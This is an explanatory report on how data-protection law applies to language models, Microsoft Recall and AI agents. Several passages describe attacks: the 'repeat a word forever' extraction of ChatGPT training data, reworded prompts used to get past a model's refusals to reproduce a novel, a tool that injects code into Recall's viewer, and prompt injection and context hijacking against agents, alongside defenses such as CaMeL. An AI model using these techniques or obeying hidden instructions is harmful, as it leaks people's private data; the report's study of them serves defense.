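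The authority considered that a model's parameters record only general relationships between tokens. The Court of Justice has treated IP addresses as personal data when they can be used to identify a particular person, but in the authority's view a word fragment or a single parameter does not identify anyone. On this view, a model that answers correctly about someone generates the answer at that moment rather than looking it up. The authority knew that researchers had extracted training data from models, but it doubted that anyone was reasonably likely to use such attacks.

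If a large language model's parameters contain no personal data, people could demand access to, or erasure of, personal data in a system's inputs and outputs, but not in the model. A company could also use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully, because the breach would end with the training.

The EDPB took a different view in Opinion 28/2024, which it issued in December 2024 at the Irish authority's request. It held that a model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, so authorities must assess each case. A developer that claims anonymity must show that anyone is very unlikely to be able to extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, including by methods that only succeed with some probability. It must also show that ordinary queries are very unlikely to produce such data, whether or not the user was trying to obtain it. Both assessments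 must take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used.

The Opinion lists the evidence an authority should look for, including how the developer chose and cleaned the data, whether it used training methods that limit memorisation, and how well the model resisted known attacks. If the documentation is inadequate, the authority may conclude that the developer has failed its duty of accountability. If the model is anonymous, earlier unlawful training does not affect the lawfulness of its later use. If it isn't, a company that adopts the model should check, as part of its own compliance, whether the developer trained it lawfully.

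Whether a model's parameters contain personal data under the GDPR depends on whether somebody can get the information back with reasonable effort, which is a question for experiments. The Hamburg paper is right that no single parameter describes a person, but no single number in a compressed telephone directory does either, and anyone with the right software can still recover the names.

### What attackers have recovered

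A standard test for memorisation gives the model the first 50 tokens of a training document and checks whether it continues with the next 50. The result depends on the probability the model assigns to each correct token. At 99% per token, it reproduces the whole passage 61% of the time (0.99⁵⁰). At 90%, it succeeds about once in 200 attempts, which is still easy for an attacker who can keep trying. At 20%, which is more like ordinary guessing, the model would never reproduce the passage in practice.

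In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models* (2021), Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training data from OpenAI's GPT-2 without having the documents in advance. They generated hundreds of thousands of texts with the model and selected 1,800 that were unusually easy for it to predict. Of these, 604 were verbatim training data. Among the verbatim texts, 46 named individuals outside news stories and 32 contained contact details, such as an address or a phone number.

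ChatGPT was harder to attack because its developer had trained it to converse instead of continuing documents. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2023) describes a way around this. The researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat a word such as "poem" forever, and after a while it stopped repeating the word and sometimes produced training text instead. For about $200 in fees, they recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages. Almost 17% of the outputs they tested contained memorised personal information.

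Newer models can hold far longer texts. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) applied the 50-token test throughout whole books and directly computed the probability of reproducing each passage. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B could reproduce passages covering 42% of the first Harry Potter novel at least half the time. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models by asking each to continue the opening of a book, then repeatedly asking for more.

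| Model | How the researchers got it to start | Share of the first Harry Potter novel recovered nearly word for word |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Many reworded prompts to get past its refusals | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A plain request | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | A plain request | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | Many more reworded prompts, until it refused to continue | 4.0% |

These results show that parameters can hold more than general patterns. But memorisation rises steeply with repetition, model size and prompt length, and while a bestseller appears on the web thousands of times, Mia Keller's address may appear only once. It is also much easier to collect whatever a model reveals than to extract a particular person's details. The $200 attack therefore shows that extraction is cheap, but it does not show that anyone can look up a chosen stranger.

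A weaker kind of attack, *membership inference*, tries only to tell whether a text was in the training data. For *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained many models of up to a billion parameters to test it. Given one text from the training data and one from outside it, the attack picked the right one less than 70% of the time in realistic conditions, compared with 50% for guessing. A developer could cite this result in its favour, but the EDPB's Opinion requires the likelihood of extraction to be insignificant for *any* person in the data, and an average can hide a few people whose details the model has memorised.

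Courts have faced a similar question in copyright cases. In November 2025, a regional court in Munich held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics, because the models reproduced them in response to simple prompts. The same month, the High Court in London held that the image model Stable Diffusion was not an "infringing copy", because it did not store the pictures it was trained on. Neither case was about personal data, but the Munich court's reasoning is closer to the EDPB's position than to Hamburg's.

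### Training a model that cannot depend on one document

A developer can try to prevent memorisation during training instead of testing for it afterwards. The usual method is differential privacy, applied much as in Google's keyboard system but to single examples instead of phones' updates:

1. The software draws a random batch of examples and computes a separate gradient for each.
2. It shortens, or *clips*, any gradient longer than a fixed limit C.
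3. It adds up the clipped gradients and adds random noise in proportion to C.
4. It divides by the batch size B and updates the model.

In symbols, where gᵢ is the gradient of example i and σ sets the amount of noise, the model moves against

(1/B) · [ Σᵢ gᵢ · min(1, C/‖gᵢ‖) + noise with standard deviation σC ]

Suppose the model has only two parameters, C is 1, and a page with an unusual door code produces the gradient (3, 4). Its length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the software shrinks it to (0.6, 0.8). The noise can easily hide a change of that size. The model can still learn a rule of grammar, because 100,000 examples all push the parameters in much the same direction.

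In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter model that it had trained from scratch with differential privacy. It was then the largest openly available model of its kind. Google states a guarantee of ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. Under this guarantee, an investigator who thinks there is a 0.1% chance that a certain passage was in the training data could raise that estimate to at most 0.7% by studying the model. Google detected no memorisation when it ran the 50-token test.

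The loss in quality was large. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, VaultGemma scored 11.2%, while Google's Gemma 3 model of the same size scored 39.8%. On a set of hard school science questions, mostly with four options each, VaultGemma scored 26.5% and Gemma 3 scored 38.4%, while guessing would score about 25%. Google said VaultGemma performed roughly as well as ordinary models from five years earlier.

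Part of that loss is inherent in the method, because the algorithm cannot distinguish a rare fact from a private one. The rest depends on computing power. *Scaling Laws for Differentially Private Language Models* (McKenna, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that a developer with a fixed budget should train a much smaller model on much larger batches than usual, so that more examples share the same noise. A company can use these figures to argue that differential privacy is not yet the state of the art for a general assistant, but that argument is harder to make for a model that only sorts emails.

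### The unit that the guarantee protects

VaultGemma's privacy guarantee, with an ε of 2, covers one sequence of 1,024 tokens, or about 750 words. Google split long documents into several sequences and packed short ones together. The guarantee for Google's best keyboard model of 2023 has an ε of 4.49 but covers everything one phone contributes to a training run, so VaultGemma's lower ε does not by itself mean stronger privacy.

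If Mia Keller appears in a single sequence, the model will behave almost as if it had never seen her. The guarantee weakens quickly if she appears in more sequences, because the values of ε add up. The table shows the worst case, ignoring δ.

| Sequences that mention her | ε for all of them together | Largest increase in the odds | A 1-in-1,000 suspicion can rise to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.4 times | 0.7% |
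| 2 | 4 | 55 times | 5% |
| 5 | 10 | 22,000 times | 96% |
| 10 | 20 | 485 million times | practically 100% |

The mathematical guarantee provides almost no protection once a fact is mentioned five or more times, though actual leakage would usually be far smaller than the guarantee allows. Google acknowledges that VaultGemma can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain, and that it would be better to protect each user's data as a whole where a developer can tell which data belongs to whom.

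Charles, Ganesh and colleagues (2024) showed in *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models with User-Level Differential Privacy* that this is feasible when later adapting a model to a known group of users. Web text does not come with a list of users. A forum post by one person may describe three others, and two pages about "M. Keller" may or may not be about the same person.

### Comparing a model with and without one person

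The EDPB has since proposed a test that closely resembles differential privacy. Paragraph 71 of its draft guidelines on anonymisation explains how a controller can show that a conclusion about someone does not rely on that person's data, and so does not breach the "no inference" criterion. Ideally, the controller traces how somebody reached the conclusion. Where software is too opaque for that, the controller can compare the results produced with and without the person's records.

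A footnote states this in symbols. D is the original dataset, and D′ is a copy from which the controller has removed all data about John Smith. A is the process that turns either dataset into supposedly anonymous data. If an inference about Smith "works in the same way" for A(D) and A(D′), the EDPB concludes that it comes from data about the general population rather than from his.

Differential privacy compares the results for the same pair of datasets and also permits conclusions about people in general. In one of the EDPB's examples, a bank learns from old loans that people with certain characteristics tend not to repay, and applies that finding to a new customer. The conclusion may hurt the customer, but the old data can still be anonymous because it never included the customer's records.

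The test also deals with Hamburg's best point, that a correct statement about someone may be a lucky prediction. If a model correctly completes "Mia Keller's phone number is", and a model trained the same way but without her data does not, the first model must have got the number from her data.

However, the EDPB sets no value for ε. Taken literally, "the same way" would mean an ε of zero. A developer could then remove everybody's data, one person at a time, without changing the model, so the model could not have learned anything from it. Some influence from each person's data therefore has to be acceptable, but the draft says only that the likelihood of identification must be insignificant. No formula converts that into a value of ε. A developer that reports ε = 2 gives an authority useful information, but no legal rule makes this value sufficient.

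The unit of data is also different. The footnote describes removing all data relating to Smith, including what others wrote about him, whereas VaultGemma's guarantee covers the removal of one sequence. To match the footnote, Google would have to find every mention of every person in trillions of tokens.

In another respect, the EDPB asks for less than differential privacy does. Differential privacy has to hold for every possible dataset and output, while the footnote compares one real dataset with one altered copy, for one inference at a time. An ordinary model could pass this test for John Smith's phone number without any mathematical guarantee. Checking would require retraining the model, and because training involves randomness, retraining it once would prove little. Developers can get a rough answer with less work by planting invented records in the training data and checking whether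 the model repeats them. If retraining is impossible, the draft allows a controller to argue that the inference could have come from general knowledge or population data, a presumption that others can rebut.

Public figures are a problem for any version of the test. A useful assistant can name the German chancellor, but it couldn't if the developer had removed every page about him from the training data. His identity is personal data. The EDPB may regard it as "general knowledge", but the draft is unclear on whether that term covers public facts about one person. If it doesn't, hardly any general-purpose model could be anonymous, and the practical question would be whether its developer complies with the GDPR.

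### Minimising text from the web

The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) address that question for *scraping*, the automated copying of websites. The EDPB adopted this draft on the same day as its draft on anonymisation, and the public consultation closed on 30 October. The draft covers private companies that scrape training text themselves or reuse a dataset that others have scraped.

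According to the draft, data minimisation "does not prohibit" training on large volumes of data, but it requires the developer to assess, before scraping starts, which personal data the model does not need. The developer should first consider synthetic data, then define precise criteria for what to collect. It should skip categories such as bank transactions and location data when they are unnecessary, and leave out sites that mainly minors use. It should also respect site owners' objections to scraping, for example those expressed through robots.txt, a file that lists pages automated visitors should avoid.

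During and after collection, the EDPB recommends filters that recognise personal data by its format. Such a filter easily finds phone numbers and social security numbers, but it will miss a post about "the head teacher in our village who is getting divorced", which may identify the teacher to her neighbours without giving a name or number. Where feasible, the developer should also anonymise the remaining data or replace names with placeholders.

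*Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training* (Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues, 2025) reports that filtering some people's details out of the training data and retraining can cause a model to memorise other people's details. The developer therefore has to test the retrained model again, even if each deletion was correct.

*Deduplication*, the removal of repeated text, targets memorisation more directly. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022) found in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks* that models generate a passage that occurs ten times in the training data about 1,000 times as often as one that occurs once. Repetition is common. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, found one 61-word passage more than 60,000 times in a widely used collection of web pages. Models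 trained on the deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often and were no less accurate.

A developer can hardly argue that the sixty-thousandth copy is necessary, so deduplication has a much better claim to be the state of the art than differential privacy. However, simple filters miss near-copies. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye, 2024) found that a slightly altered copy can contribute up to 80% as much to memorisation as an exact one. Ten differently worded pages about Mia Keller's trial would remain after deduplication, and the model would still learn about the trial from them.

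The scraping draft lists deduplication among the extra measures that can tip the balance in favour of a developer relying on legitimate interests. It generally rules out consent because a scraper cannot ask everybody. In one example, a company collects voice recordings for a voice generator and takes no steps to protect the data or prevent misuse, so it cannot rely on legitimate interests. In another, a developer uses only text that people have manifestly made public, avoids copyrighted material whose owners object, limits memorisation and helps people exercise their rights. The EDPB considers that the balance may "generally" favour such a developer. Neither example includes a limit for tolerable memorisation or a method for measuring it.

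In the draft, the EDPB also concedes that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model. *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the legal blog Privacy World, welcomes the admission but objects that the EDPB does not always adjust its demands to match. That is a fair description of the draft, but if deletion after training is impractical, it makes sense to demand more before training, when the developer can still easily remove a page.

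### The Cologne ruling on Meta

The Higher Regional Court of Cologne had already weighed similar measures in a case about Meta. In spring 2025, Meta announced that from 27 May it would train its AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram in the EU. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia applied for an injunction, which the court refused on 23 May.

The court accepted that developing AI was a legitimate interest and that Meta had no equally effective, less intrusive way to pursue it. It reasoned that developers need very large amounts of data and cannot reliably anonymise all of it. In the balancing test, it gave weight to the posts already being public and findable through search engines. Users could make their posts private or object to the training. Meta also said it had taken steps to remove identifiers such as full names, email addresses and phone numbers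 from the training data.

Most of this protection depended on users taking action or on Meta carrying out the steps it described. Because the proceedings were urgent, the court could make only a summary assessment, and it did not test whether the resulting model memorised anything. The decision is good evidence that a court will accept legitimate interests as a legal basis for training on public posts, but it does little to show that Meta's technical measures worked.

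People who do not use Facebook were a harder problem, because they cannot change the settings on a friend's post about their illness. Article 9 also bans the processing of health data without a further justification. The Cologne court drew on the Court of Justice's 2019 ruling in *GC and Others*, which applies the ban on sensitive data to search engines only within their "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". It concluded that the ban takes effect for such incidental data once the person concerned asks for removal.

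The EDPB's scraping draft relies on the same judgment but requires much more. It accepts the comparison with a search engine only case by case, and only for sensitive data that a developer collects unintentionally and can't reliably detect in advance. The developer must filter before collecting, delete such data as soon as it finds any, test whether the model resists extraction, block sensitive outputs and keep monitoring them. The developer should act without waiting for people to find their own medical history in a training set.

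Output filters are useful only while the developer runs the model. When a company publishes the parameters, as Meta did with Llama, anyone can download them and switch the filters off. For such models, protection has to come from the training data and the training method.

### The EU governments' rule for AI

The Council's position of 21 October 2026 would add an Article 88bis to the GDPR, under which companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interests, without consent. Cornelißen points out that many developers already rely on this basis, and that the balancing test remains because it is part of Article 6(1)(f).

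The Commission's original version of the proposal, Article 88c, offered an unconditional right to object and more transparency, according to a note by the Council of the EU. In April 2026 the member states opposed the article altogether, Agence Europe reported in *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. The EDPB and the EDPS, by contrast, had supported the idea, provided it came with safeguards.

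In September the Irish presidency brought the article back. ETUCE, the teachers' federation, complained in *Students are not for Data Mining* (2026) that the leaked draft had dropped the Commission's provisions on children, data minimisation, transparency and objection. According to Ströbele Romero's *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* (2026), a later draft added the right to object under Article 21 after several governments pressed for it.

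The restored right is weaker than the one the Commission proposed. Under Article 21, a person has to give reasons relating to their particular situation, and the company can refuse if it has compelling grounds that outweigh them. The Council's text also requires safeguards, whatever the legal basis.

The exception for sensitive data allows such data to be present only incidentally, and the company must delete what it finds. If deletion is technically impossible, the company must keep the data out of the model's outputs and away from third parties. EDRi examined an earlier version of this exception in March, in its *Assessment of the first draft*, and objected that it still let sensitive data remain inside AI systems.

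In *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days after the vote, noyb calls the new article a "digital expropriation". It argues that companies could use almost anything they have collected, including decades-old chats and data about people who were never their customers. It adds that the references to Article 21 and to the general duty to take technical and organisational measures change nothing, because both apply anyway.

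The claim that AI processing would become "automatically" lawful goes too far if, as Cornelißen reports, the balancing test survives. ETUCE warns more precisely that naming AI development in law as a legitimate interest could create a presumption that it is valuable, which would tilt the balance before anyone has looked at the particular case.

EDRi wants the provision deleted because it believes the GDPR should not single out a technology and the existing legal bases are flexible enough. In the Council, Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia also objected that the provision was not technology-neutral, and Spain wanted companies to keep having to justify their use of real data. EDRi also warns against treating training as a purpose of its own. In its view, a company that trains a model to detect fraud should have to justify using people's data for detecting fraud rather than for "training AI".

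The think tank CERRE takes the opposite view in *Making Data Protection Fit for the Age of AI* (2026), welcoming the Commission's version because legal uncertainty has held back European developers. The Cologne ruling and the EDPB's drafts have already removed some of that uncertainty, though a court could still depart from either. According to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026), Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's overall position, but Germany's reported complaints were about other parts of the package.

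Neither version settles whether a model's parameters contain personal data, and the right to object depends on the answer. Someone who objects before training can have their pages left out, but if they object a year later, when the model can already reproduce their address, they can currently expect little more than an output filter.

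## Assistants and agents that read a user's own files

A language model that never memorised Mia Keller's address can still give it out if it can read the address in a friend's inbox. Software companies increasingly give their assistants this kind of access because assistants are more useful when they can search a user's messages, files and browsing history. Microsoft's Recall, a feature of Windows 11, was designed to do this while keeping all the data on the user's computer.

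### Microsoft Recall

Microsoft announced Recall in May 2024 for its Copilot+ PCs, which have a chip for running AI models locally. Recall takes a picture of the screen every few seconds and indexes the text and images in it. A user who types "red barn" can then find a web page or photograph they saw last month.

Two days after the announcement, Fortune (2024) reported that the ICO and Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises Microsoft in the EU, had asked the company for information. Microsoft defended Recall by saying that its data are "only stored locally" and that the company does not access them. Neither authority appears to have published a decision.

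Local storage did not make the first version safe. It kept the screenshots alongside a large unencrypted database of what the user had done, which early testers found "trivially easy to steal", according to Ars Technica's *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems* (2024). Microsoft postponed the release and rebuilt the feature. Microsoft's *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes how the new version works:

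1. Recall stays off unless the user turns it on, and it requires the user to register a face or fingerprint.
2. It skips private browsing and any apps or websites the user has excluded. A filter tries to keep out passwords, card numbers and national ID numbers.
3. It encrypts each snapshot with a separate key, and also encrypts the search index. An *enclave*, a part of memory isolated even from the computer's administrators, protects the keys.
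4. To search, the user has to prove who they are. The enclave then decrypts the relevant snapshots and releases only what the user asked for. The permission expires after a while.

The enclave is a trusted execution environment, like those in Apple's and Google's data centres, but its main purpose is to protect the data from other software on the same computer.

Microsoft released this version to all Copilot+ PCs in April 2025. A year later the security researcher Alexander Hagenah, whose earlier tool had extracted the unencrypted database, showed a way to copy data from the new one. The enclave passes decrypted snapshots to an ordinary program that displays them, and Hagenah's tool inserts its own code into that program. The tool works without administrator rights once the user opens Recall and logs in. Hagenah considered the enclave secure and the display program the weak point.

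Microsoft classified the report as "not a vulnerability" because the tool does not bypass a security boundary, according to Windows Central's *The vault is solid, the delivery truck is not*. Hagenah did not break the encryption, and malware on a user's account can usually read that user's files anyway. But in 2024 Microsoft had presented the expiring permission as a restriction on malware that tries to "ride along" with a login, as Hagenah's tool does. Recall also gives such malware far more to steal, since few people would otherwise keep pictures of every page they open.

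The filter has gaps too. Tom's Guide's *Microsoft's Windows Recall is reportedly still capturing passwords and Social Security numbers* (2025) reports that it failed "in many cases" when The Register tested it that year. It left out a bank account's number but saved screens showing the balance and deposits, according to The BL:UF's *Microsoft Rebuilt Windows Recall After a Security Disaster*. As with scraped web text, much private information has no fixed format that a filter could recognise.

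By April 2026, fewer than 10% of Windows 11 PCs could run Recall, according to GeekWire's *One year after its rocky launch, Microsoft's Windows Recall still raises security* (2026). Microsoft was reportedly reconsidering the feature.

### Local storage and data minimisation

Recall's architecture determines who can see the data, but data minimisation also concerns how much data there is, and Recall creates a lot that would not otherwise exist. If it took a picture every five seconds, it would produce 5,760 in an eight-hour working day, though the user may want to find only one of them again.

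Microsoft could defend keeping nearly every snapshot if the purpose is to let people find anything they have ever seen on their computer, since nobody knows in advance which snapshot they will need. But that purpose is so broad that it excludes almost nothing. A narrower purpose, such as finding web pages again, would need only a list of addresses and some text.

OpenAI introduced Computer History for the Mac in August 2026. It records clicks, typing and switches between apps instead of pictures, according to Windows Central's *ChatGPT adds Windows 11's most hated feature to Mac*. ChatGPT turns these records into a searchable timeline and "memories". Notebookcheck reports that Computer History reached the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK on 20 August.

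Microsoft has been testing an app codenamed Project Pantheon, which stores only the pages, files and other items that a user chooses to save. The company has not announced the app or said that it will replace Recall, according to *Microsoft’s Project Pantheon could be the Recall alternative Windows 11 needs* (Huculak, 2026).

| | Recall | Computer History | Project Pantheon (test version) |
|---|---|---|---|
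| What it records | Pictures of the screen every few seconds | Clicks, typing, shortcuts and app switches | Items the user saves |
| How it starts | The user turns it on | The user turns it on | The user saves each item |
| Protection of the stored data | Encryption, with keys in an enclave | None for the memory files, which are plain text | Not settled |
| Where the AI runs | On the computer | In the cloud | In the cloud, at least for some models |

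Pantheon collects much less data than Recall but may send more of it off the device. Computer History deletes its raw event files after 48 hours, TweakTown reports, which helps with storage limitation. However, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new ChatGPT feature logs your keystrokes*, the memories made from those files remain on the Mac as unencrypted text, much like the database that Microsoft had to withdraw. An authority assessing any of these products would have to examine separately how much data the product collects, where the data is held and how well it is secured.

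### The household exemption and the people on the screen

The GDPR may not apply to the user. Article 2(2)(c) exempts an individual's processing "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", and a recital gives private correspondence and address books as examples. Someone who uses Recall at home to find recipes and old messages is very likely exempt, even though the snapshots contain friends' messages.

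The Court of Justice reads the word "purely" strictly. In *Ryneš* (2014), the exemption did not cover a man whose home security camera also filmed the public street. Ana also loses the exemption if she is a self-employed therapist and Recall captures her patients' notes. On a work laptop, her employer would normally be the controller.

Microsoft cannot use Ana's exemption, just as Apple cannot with Siri, but that does not prove that Microsoft is a controller or processor of her snapshots. A company can be a controller without access to the data, so the answer depends on who decides why and how the data is processed. Ana switches Recall on for her own purposes, and she can exclude apps and limit how long it keeps snapshots. Microsoft decided that Recall would capture the whole screen, how often it would do so, and what the filter would try to leave out.

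Suppose Ben sends Ana a photograph set to disappear after one viewing. Kaspersky's *Should you disable Microsoft Recall in 2025?* (2025) points out that Recall will keep a copy if she has it on. If Ana is exempt from the GDPR, Ben has no right under it to make her erase the copy. If Microsoft is not a controller either, nobody owes him any duty under the GDPR.

This gap is not entirely new, since Ana could always have photographed her screen, which the law treats as a private matter. But she would then have chosen to keep Ben's photograph. With Recall, she may not know she has a copy, and it exists because of how Microsoft designed the software. This is the best argument for treating Microsoft as at least a joint controller, though no court appears to have tested it. The ePrivacy consent rule would not help Ben, because it requires the consent of the person using the device.

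Windows Central reports that the messaging app Signal, the Brave browser and the ad blocker AdGuard have all introduced features that stop Recall from capturing them. Signal's feature protects people like Ben better than any right they can clearly enforce.

### Why "assist the user" limits nothing

Recall only finds things, while an *AI agent* also acts on them. The agent calls tools such as a mail program, a file search or a web browser, and decides after each step what to do next. An agent that runs in the cloud sends what it reads to its provider, so the provider can't argue that local storage keeps it out of the processing.

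According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT's memory can draw on past chats, uploaded files and connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the plan and region. This data can come from many parts of a person's life, so something a user wrote about their health could influence the help they get with a job application.

Data minimisation permits whatever data is necessary for the purpose, so a vague purpose sets a weak limit. If the purpose is to book a dentist's appointment, the agent needs Ana's calendar and telephone number but not her bank statements. If the purpose is to "assist the user", almost any document could be useful. Her bank statements might help the agent choose an affordable dentist, and her messages to her sister might reveal that she is afraid of drills.

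Companies word their purposes for processing personal data broadly. OpenAI's *EU privacy policy* lists "To provide, analyse, and maintain our Services" and "To personalize and customize your experience across our Services". Users can learn roughly what a company does from such wording, but an engineer could not use it to decide whether an agent may open a particular folder.

Hahn and Alva (2026), in *Privacy by Architecture Makes AI Compliance Work*, argue that an agent's purpose limit must be built into the software as well as written into the contract. Otherwise, they write, "assist the user" becomes permission "to do nearly anything". They want developers to restrict which tools an agent can call, which data and memories it can use, whether data can move between contexts, and whether anyone may use the results for training. They also want the agent to have to ask the user before certain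 actions.

Suppose Ana asks her agent to book a table for dinner with Ben. The software could give the agent access to her calendar and a booking site, but not to her files or bank account. The agent could use a memory reserved for social plans, which would exclude her medical chats. Labels could mark Ben's messages as private, and the software that carries out the agent's actions would block labelled text from the booking form. If the restaurant asked about allergies, Ana would see exactly what the agent proposed to send and could approve or reject it.

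These controls have weaknesses. Someone has to decide what counts as a separate context, which is difficult when a dinner with a colleague belongs to both work and personal life. Labels have to stay attached to the information when a model rewords a private message in a summary. Frequent requests for confirmation teach people to click "yes" without reading, so it makes sense to reserve them for disclosures to outsiders.

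### Tests of two designs

In *AirGapAgent*, Google researchers Bagdasarian, Yi and colleagues (2024) tested a way to restrict an agent's data before the agent deals with a third party. The agent holds a user's personal details, and the third party might be a restaurant's booking system. The third party can lie to get more information, for instance by claiming that it needs the guest's health records for a medical emergency. The researchers call this *context hijacking*.

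The design uses two models. The first sees all of the user's data and the task, but nothing the third party writes, and it selects the details the task needs. The second talks to the third party and receives only those details from the user's data, so the third party cannot trick it into revealing health records that were left out.

An ordinary agent based on Google's Gemini Ultra protected 94% of the data it was supposed to withhold when nobody attacked it. A single misleading message reduced that to 45%. The two-model design protected 97% under the same attack, and the agent could reportedly still do its job. The remaining 3% matters because the first model can select too much data. The design also relies on somebody describing the task correctly at the start.

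*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL, which controls where data can go. It is meant to stop *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that the agent will read. Suppose Ana asks her agent to send her landlord the document he requested in his last email:

1. One model sees only Ana's request. It writes a short program that finds the email, identifies the document, fetches it and sends it to the landlord.
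2. A second model reads the email and returns the document's name. It cannot use any tools.
3. The software that runs the program attaches a label to every piece of data, recording where it came from and who may read it.
4. Before each action, the software checks the labels against a set of rules. If they don't allow the action, it stops or asks Ana.

If the email contains a hidden instruction to forward Ana's medical letters to a stranger, nothing happens, because the program has no such step and the email cannot add one. The landlord could still trick the second model into naming a medical letter as the document he wants. The labels are there for this case, because they show that he is not allowed to read it.

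CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a collection of tests with simulated email, banking and travel services, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without protection. But it guarantees that no attack in the text can cause an action the rules forbid. That guarantee is much stronger than a high score against known attacks, though it depends on the quality of the rules and labels. CaMeL also does not stop a malicious email from making the agent give Ana a false summary.

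AirGapAgent limits what the model in contact with outsiders receives, which is a form of data minimisation under the GDPR. CaMeL prevents data from being used or disclosed in ways the rules don't allow, which is closer to the GDPR's duties of purpose limitation and security. It would allow a program to read Ana's whole mailbox to find one email, as long as the program disclosed nothing forbidden. Neither design by itself prevents the agent's provider from seeing the data. Google's keyboard system addresses that problem by enforcing purpose rules through encryption, but it works with a fixed list of programs, whereas an agent writes a new plan for each request.

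### What the UK regulator says about access

The ICO set out its "early thoughts" on agents in a Tech Futures report. One of its main findings is that an agent's design and architecture affect how data-protection law applies, so choices about which data and tools the agent can reach "really matter". The ICO warns against agents that have no clear purpose or are connected to databases their tasks don't require.

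The ICO's chapter *Data protection and privacy risks* says that organisations should not let an agent use information "just because it might be useful in the future", and must have a justifiable reason for each use. The ICO compares this with the security principle of *least privilege*, which gives each employee or program only the access its work requires. It suggests selecting tools and databases carefully, masking personal details and having the agent ask a person before it uses personal information.

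The ICO also expects suppliers to do much of this work. Members of the public are unlikely to know how to set up and update an agent's controls, so a provider that gives Ana a page of switches and leaves the rest to her has not done enough. The ICO adds that an agent may infer health or other sensitive data even when its task is unrelated. The organisation then needs a legal basis and a further justification for using such data, or it can use technical measures to restrict the agent.

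The people and companies the ICO consulted disagreed about how much access an agent should start with. Many wanted users to choose in advance what information the agent could use for each purpose. Some suggested widening access as the agent proves reliable, while others preferred wide access from the start because context improves the results. The ICO's principle fits the first two approaches better, but the ICO concedes that it is "currently unclear" which technical measures will allow agents to be both effective and compliant.

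Since 12 May 2026, regulations have required the ICO to prepare a code of practice on AI and automated decisions, according to Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (2026). Later that month, the ICO (2026) said it also planned dedicated guidance on agents.

### When nobody knows in advance what a task needs

Least privilege works well for a payroll clerk, whose tasks are much the same every month. It is harder to apply to an agent, because people use agents for tasks they haven't worked out themselves. Suppose Ana asks her agent to dispute a telephone bill. The agent starts with the bill, which refers to a contract in her files. The contract mentions a discount that the company confirmed in a chat, and her bank statement shows that she has already paid part of the amount. Nobody could have listed these four sources before the agent opened the first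 one.

CaMeL has trouble with such tasks because it fixes the plan before reading the data. It cannot safely follow a request like "do whatever this email asks", since the email's contents would then determine what the agent does. AirGapAgent has a similar limitation, because the second model cannot answer a legitimate question from the company if the first model left out the necessary information.

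An agent could instead start with narrow access and request more when it finds a specific reason. After reading the bill, it would ask to search Ana's files for a contract with that company, and the software would let it open the matching document but not the rest of the folder. This takes longer and interrupts Ana more often, but the agent has to state a reason for each extension, which is close to the justification the ICO asks for. The software should check that reason against Ana's original request, because an instruction hidden in an email could make the agent give a false one.

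The provider also has to show that the limits work. Hahn and Alva propose testing before release whether an agent reads data outside its task, keeps information unnecessarily or can be manipulated through prompt injection. They also ask whether the organisation can reconstruct which data the agent used and why. Their article reports no results from such tests. They cite American enforcement cases, including an order that requires the pharmacy chain Rite Aid to test AI before using it for high-risk purposes, but they describe no case about an agent that read more than its task needed. Their argument that purpose limits should be technical is persuasive, but the cases do not show that authorities already require technical limits for agents.

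A provider could produce the missing evidence with a test similar to the one Biega and colleagues ran on film ratings. It could run the agent on several hundred realistic tasks, first with access to a whole test mailbox and then with access that starts narrow. It would then compare how many tasks the agent completes and how many irrelevant messages it opens under each arrangement. If the agent completed nearly as many tasks with narrow access, the provider would struggle to defend giving it the whole mailbox. In live use, the provider would need a log of what the agent opened. That log would be a detailed record of Ana's affairs, so the same limits on access and storage would apply to it.

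## How authorities review designs before launch and punish them afterwards

Even if a provider had good test results for its agent, a data-protection authority would rarely see them before launch. The GDPR has no approval stage like the one for new medicines. Under Article 36, a company has to consult its authority in advance only if its own impact assessment shows a high risk that it cannot reduce. The authority then has eight weeks to give written advice, or 14 in complex cases. If no consultation is required, the company launches on its own judgement, and the authority learns about the design beforehand only if one contacts the other.

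### Finterai: banks that share models instead of customer records

Banks have to look for money laundering, but a single bank sees too few cases to recognise it reliably. Suppose a bank has found 40 laundering cases among millions of payments. A detector trained on so few examples will flag many innocent customers, and staff will have to check each one by hand. Ten such banks would have 400 examples between them, but payment records are personal data, so the banks cannot simply pool them.

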